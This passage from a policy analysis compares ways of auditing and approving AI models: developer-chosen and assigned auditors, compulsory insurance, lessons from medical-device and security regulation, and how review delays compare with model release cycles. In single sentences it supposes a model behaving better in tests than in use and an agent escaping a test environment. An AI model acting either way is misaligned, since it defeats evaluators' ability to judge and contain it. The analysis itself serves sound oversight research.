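Supporters of private auditing expect competition to improve auditing methods. Fathom, a non-profit that turned Ball's proposal into model legislation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing competing organisations instead of writing one testing method into law. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that this approach can adapt as AI and best practice change. They have a point, since a test written into a statute in 2026 could be useless by 2028, and a single agency might be slow to replace it.

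The Institute for Law and AI objects that developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that certify them. An auditor could then win clients by offering better tests, lower prices, quicker work or an easier pass. Developers have good reason to want better tests, since a thorough audit may find a flaw that would otherwise have embarrassed them. But a developer that is behind schedule and suspects its model will fail has a strong reason to want an easier pass.

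Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether anyone besides the developer can tell a good audit from a bad one. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors with accountancy firms, which risk their reputation when they approve a company's books, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's. The example also supports the other side, because the risk to its reputation did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts.

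Reputation is an even weaker safeguard if failures are rare. Suppose two auditors have five clients each. Each of the strict auditor's clients has a 1% chance of a catastrophic failure in a year, and each of the lenient auditor's clients has a 2% chance. After five years, the strict auditor has a 78% chance of a clean record, and the lenient one has a 60% chance. Neither the public nor the regulator could reliably tell from these records which auditor is stricter.

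Revoking licences after failures would therefore happen too late and too rarely to prevent leniency. Regulators would learn much more by retesting a sample of the models that auditors had passed, as the back-checks in the Gujarat pollution trial did for audited plants. The FRONTIER Act's ground for revocation could allow this, since it refers to inadequate protection and does not require a disaster.

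### Assigned auditors, pooled fees and liability

A public body could assign auditors to developers. Auditors would then compete to impress that body instead of their clients. They could do so through the quality of their methods, and the body could give more work to those whose findings held up best. The body could also favour friends or cheap bidders, so it would need to publish its criteria for assigning work. Developers might reasonably ask to reject an auditor that also worked for a close rival.

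Illinois already has part of a system for pooling developers' fees in a central fund. Latham & Watkins note that the state will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act, and legislators could extend that charge to cover the audits. The fund could also buy computing credits, so auditors would not have to ask the companies they audit for them.

The law could also make auditors liable to people harmed by a failure that a careful audit would have caught. Victims of the PIP implants had to argue for years over whether a notified body owed them anything, and a clear rule would avoid that. But a small auditor could not pay for a catastrophe, so beyond a certain point larger damages would no longer affect its behaviour. Liability might also drive careful firms out of a market that already has too few. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act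 in good faith and follow established practice, as long as victims still have a remedy.

### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law and AI would require developers to buy liability insurance for harm their models might cause, instead of paying for certification. The insurer would assess the risk, directly or through an auditor it hired, and set the premium. If its assessment was too lenient, it would lose money on claims. An auditor working for the insurer would therefore have a client that wanted to know about problems, as auditors did when global brands sent them to inspect suppliers' factories.

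The incentive weakens for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance a year of causing $50 billion of damage, and the policy pays at most $1 billion. The insurer expects to lose $10 million a year, so its premium would reflect only 2% of the $500 million in expected damage to society. A higher limit would help, but insurers might refuse to offer it, particularly when they have no past claims to help them estimate the risk. Some have already asked governments about excluding AI risks from their policies, according to Brundage and colleagues.

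Insurance also depends on which harms the courts will make developers pay for. Ball's certificate would remove claims over misuse by users, so insurers would no longer have a reason to care whether a developer had tried to prevent it. A legislature that adopted both plans would have to limit the certificate's protection, or insurers would ignore some of the risks the certificate was supposed to reduce.

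## Whether evidence from medical devices applies to AI

Whether evidence from medical devices applies to AI depends on how much the two differ in ways that affect review. One difference is the amount of past data. Insurers can estimate the risk of a hip implant from thousands of earlier operations, but they have no such record for a catastrophe caused by AI, and neither do assessors who must approve a frontier model before release.

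### Six conditions for approval regulation

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) sets out six conditions that make "approval regulation" workable. Under approval regulation, a regulator requires a firm to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may take the next step, such as selling it. Carpenter and Ezell derived the conditions mainly from drug regulation, but they consider device regulation similar. The table applies the conditions to AI as it stood in late 2026.

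| Condition | Implant | High-risk AI system | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The product is identifiable | Yes: it has a fixed design and a legal class | Mostly: its use defines it, but updates can change it | Partly: laws set thresholds, but users can alter a model |
| The firms are identifiable | Yes: the maker submits the file | Mostly: the provider is known, but its customers' settings also matter | Yes for leading developers; no for everyone who adapts an open-weight model |
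| Tests can measure the risks | Mostly: doctors can count known kinds of failure | Partly: testers can measure error rates, but not every effect on people's lives | Partly for abilities such as hacking; hardly at all for the chance of a catastrophe |
| Outsiders can observe testing | Yes, if the device needs a trial | Yes with a notified body; otherwise only after sale | Partly: developers control most access |
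| Outsiders can observe development | Mostly: hospitals and insurers rarely accept unapproved devices | Poorly: a small team can build one unnoticed | Partly: large training runs need huge data centres, but internal use is hidden |
| The industry is manageable | Yes: each field has few makers, and doctors help enforce the rules | Poorly: many small providers work in many fields | Yes for developers; no for the businesses that build on their models |

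In 2024 Carpenter and Ezell thought the conditions for approving frontier models might not yet exist, though they did not rule out that these conditions could develop. One of their worries was that cheaper training could bring in many small developers. That worry has weakened, because a handful of companies still led the field at the end of 2026.

Access to test results has improved less. Developers of the largest models used to have to report safety tests to the federal government, but officials now depend on voluntary access. Even established regulators struggle to enforce testing. Companies owed the FDA 85 follow-up studies on drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had completed only 26.

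The largest gap between medicine and AI is still in measuring risk. Drug reviewers know to look for liver damage and can estimate how often it occurs, whereas AI testers mostly look for dangers that someone has already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare such testing with financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model may also behave better in a test than in use. The attack on Hugging Face gave investigators a real failure to study, but one incident is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

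Most of these conditions matter as much to a private assessor as to a public agency. A notified body also needs a defined product and informative tests, and changing the type of assessor will not provide these where AI lacks them.

### Changes after release

Doctors can pool the experience of thousands of patients who have the same implant. Carpenter and Ezell point out that this is harder with AI, because further training or new tools can change how a model behaves. A failure rate for one version may not hold for the next. Recall studies like Hwang's, which treat each device as one product with one approval date, would therefore be hard to repeat for AI.

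Small changes can add up to a dangerous AI product, as they did with metal-on-metal hips, and AI developers make such changes much faster than device makers do. A law that requires review before release must also specify which updates need a new review, as the FDA's change plans do for AI devices.

Being able to change a product also makes some mistakes easier to correct. Removing a bad hip takes surgery, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it from every user at once, as Anthropic did in June 2026. The developer can also record how people use the model. Grennan and Town found that good surveillance of stents after sale could replace much of the testing before sale, and this may be even truer of hosted AI models. But surveillance can replace testing only for harms that are common enough to notice and mild enough to tolerate while the developer fixes them.

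### Harm before release

An implant that fails its trials usually goes unused and so harms nobody, but a frontier model can cause harm while only its developer uses it, for instance if an agent escapes a test environment or someone steals the weights. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether developers should need approval for some earlier steps, such as a large training run or certain changes to a trained model. The FDA's control over trials of high-risk devices is a partial precedent for such approvals.

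The studies of recalls and approval times mostly start when a device goes on sale, so they provide no evidence about harm from AI models that developers use internally before release. A long wait for approval could even increase that harm by extending the time a company uses a powerful model that outsiders have not examined.

Evidence about inspections is more useful for AI. Announced visits missed the fraud at the breast implant maker PIP, while unannounced follow-up checks exposed false pollution readings in Gujarat. An inspector could visit an AI developer unannounced to check its security and its internal use of models, whether or not it ever sells those models.

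### Copies that nobody can recall

A device maker can stop selling a faulty implant and try to trace the patients who have it, but mistakenly approving an open-weight model cannot be undone. If this permanence doubles the harm from a bad product, the required chance that the product is good rises from 80% to 89% in the approval model used earlier.

Copies of AI models also cross borders. A faulty stent in a German patient did not endanger anyone in Ohio, which is partly why researchers could compare the European and American systems. But if the most lenient country approves an open-weight model, people everywhere can download it. Developers could then choose among countries much as device makers choose among notified bodies. Carpenter and Ezell argue that common international rules would matter far more for AI than for medicine. They also point out that Europe's drug rules moved towards the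 stricter American ones, which is a reason to doubt that standards must fall.

### Harm to people who never chose the product

A patient who receives an implant bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit. With hiring software, the employer benefits while applicants suffer from its errors. A criminal who uses a frontier model to attack a hospital can hurt people who have never heard of the model.

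This limits how far the economic studies apply to AI. Grennan and Town could infer the quality of stents from doctors' choices, but an employer's decision to buy hiring software shows only that the software suits the employer, not that it treats applicants fairly. For AI, the same method would miss harm to outsiders such as job applicants and would probably understate the value of testing.

The Gujarat trial is a closer match to AI because pollution mostly harms people other than the factory and its customers. Its lessons about who should choose, pay and check auditors are therefore more applicable.

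### How long a review would hold up a frontier model

A review of about a month would match the 30 days of early access in the June 2026 order. Certification that took 20 months would be close to the average for medical devices under Europe's current rules.

OpenAI moved from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra and then to GPT-6.2 Astra between late June and mid-November 2026. Anthropic moved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 and then to Fable 5.2 between June and 9 November. Each company therefore replaced its leading model about every two and a half months.

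The effect of a delay on capability can be estimated from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so

points gained during a review = 14 × months of review / 12

| | One-month review | 20-month certification |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models the developer has finished by the time of approval | 0 | 8 |
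| Rise in the best score during the wait | 1.2 points | 23 points |
| Models under review at once, if five developers each submit one every 2.5 months | 2 | 40 |

A one-month delay would set the public back by less than the gap between successive leading models. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives scores of 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 164 for Fable 5.1 and 166 for GPT-6 Astra. A 20-month delay would be much more serious, because in the summer of 2026 the public would have been using models from late 2024, when OpenAI released o1-mini (137 points) and o1 (143). Even GPT-4, which had a record run at the top of the index (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), lost first place within 20 months of its release.

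An agency needs spare capacity even if its reviews are short, because model releases come in clusters. On 26 November 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) assessed GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Neon, Fable 5.2 and several new Chinese models together. An agency staffed for two reviews at a time would have had a queue that month.

The calculation leaves out the harm that a review is meant to prevent. It also treats points on the index as a measure of usefulness. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, although two of them topped the index. The straight-line trend may not last. Epoch AI has used four measures of capability to study whether progress is speeding up, and if it is, each month of delay means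 losing more points.

The review might delay release by less than its full length, because a developer could run its own tests at the same time. An assessor of AI models might also avoid some of the queues and incomplete files that lengthen device certification. But the developer could keep using each new model internally during the review. After 20 months, its private models might be 23 points ahead of anything the public could use.

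A long certification would hurt some high-risk systems more than others. Software trained only to find tumours in X-rays can remain useful for years, but a hiring tool built on a frontier model would reach the market with a model eight versions old, unless the rules let the provider replace the model without restarting certification.

### Who audits in nine other fields

AI assurance can also be compared with auditing in other fields. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine auditing systems, eight American and one European. They cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

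Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were uncertain and could harm outsiders, where checking was expensive, where auditors saw sensitive information, and where the industry had few companies. Nuclear cybersecurity and aviation fit this pattern. Private auditors did most of the auditing of radio devices and company accounts, where there is a lot to check and the potential harm is smaller.

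Stein's team recommends dividing the assessment of frontier AI between public bodies and private auditors. Public bodies, or specialists they appoint, would test models for the most serious risks, especially when the tests need access to a model's inner workings or to secret information. Private auditors under public supervision would examine how a company is run and how well it protects its models. They could also run standard benchmarks, which need no special access.

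The recommendation is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited. The study describes who audits in each field but does not measure which arrangement works better. It assumes that governance works well when the auditor suits the conditions in the industry. Its main comparison is also limited to the United States. Stein and colleagues say that a brief look at Europe and Britain found no major deviations, yet the EU leaves the assessment of medical devices, including software, to private notified bodies. Evidently, either a government agency or a private body can assess the same products, with the same risks.

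The scores are rough too. A longer version of the study, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), rates each field from 1 to 3 on up to seven factors and averages the results. Nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66, medical devices 2.29 and accounting 1.43. Advanced AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, so people who think the risks are modest and people who fear a catastrophe could use the same method to reach opposite conclusions. Some of the measures are also odd. For example, the rating for harm to outsiders from medical devices comes from an entry in Britain's risk register about accidents with dangerous goods.

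Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US would need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI. They divided the number of auditing staff in other industries by each industry's revenue, then applied the ratios to a $25 billion AI industry. The medical device ratio gives 100 to 200 people, the aviation ratio 600 to 900, and the nuclear cybersecurity ratio 1,250 to 2,000. By this method, an AI industry with four times the revenue would need four times the staff, even if it released no more models. Stein and colleagues call the estimate simplistic for this kind of reason.

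They also asked 11 experts how many people it would take to audit one model if the risks proved serious. The four most demanding kinds of test, which include attempts by weapons experts to draw out dangerous knowledge, would each need 10 to 100 people for a month, for a total of 40 to 400 people per model. An agency reviewing two models at a time, as in the timing example, would need 80 to 800 testers. This range is wide, but it supports the estimate of hundreds better than the revenue ratios do, because it depends on the number of models. A one-month review is therefore realistic only for a well-staffed agency.

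### Lessons from American security rules

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of how to make AI developers protect their models from theft and sabotage. They compared American security rules in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals, electricity, health care and payment cards. They could not determine which approach produced the best security, because little data on companies' actual security is public.

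The clearest finding is that companies often fail to comply when nobody else checks. The health department at first relied mainly on health providers to assess how well they protected patients' records. When it began auditing a sample of them, it found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity until audits in 2019 found gaps such as missing multifactor authentication. Many contractors now need an outside assessment. Both cases are a warning about Europe's decision to let most providers of high-risk AI assess themselves.

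Outside checks did not always work either. In the payment card industry's own scheme, some approved scanning tools missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. Public oversight had different faults, such as the Department of Homeland Security's failure to update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade. These examples resemble the failures of notified bodies and of the FDA, but they are too few to establish how common each kind of failure is.

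Mitch and colleagues expect government-enforced standards to give AI developers the strongest security at the greatest cost to industry, and voluntary measures to give the weakest security at the lowest cost. This is their judgement, not a measured result, but they do give an example of how a staff shortage can undermine a strict rule. The federal programme that approves cloud computing services had too few staff to keep up with applications, and some agencies used services it had not approved.
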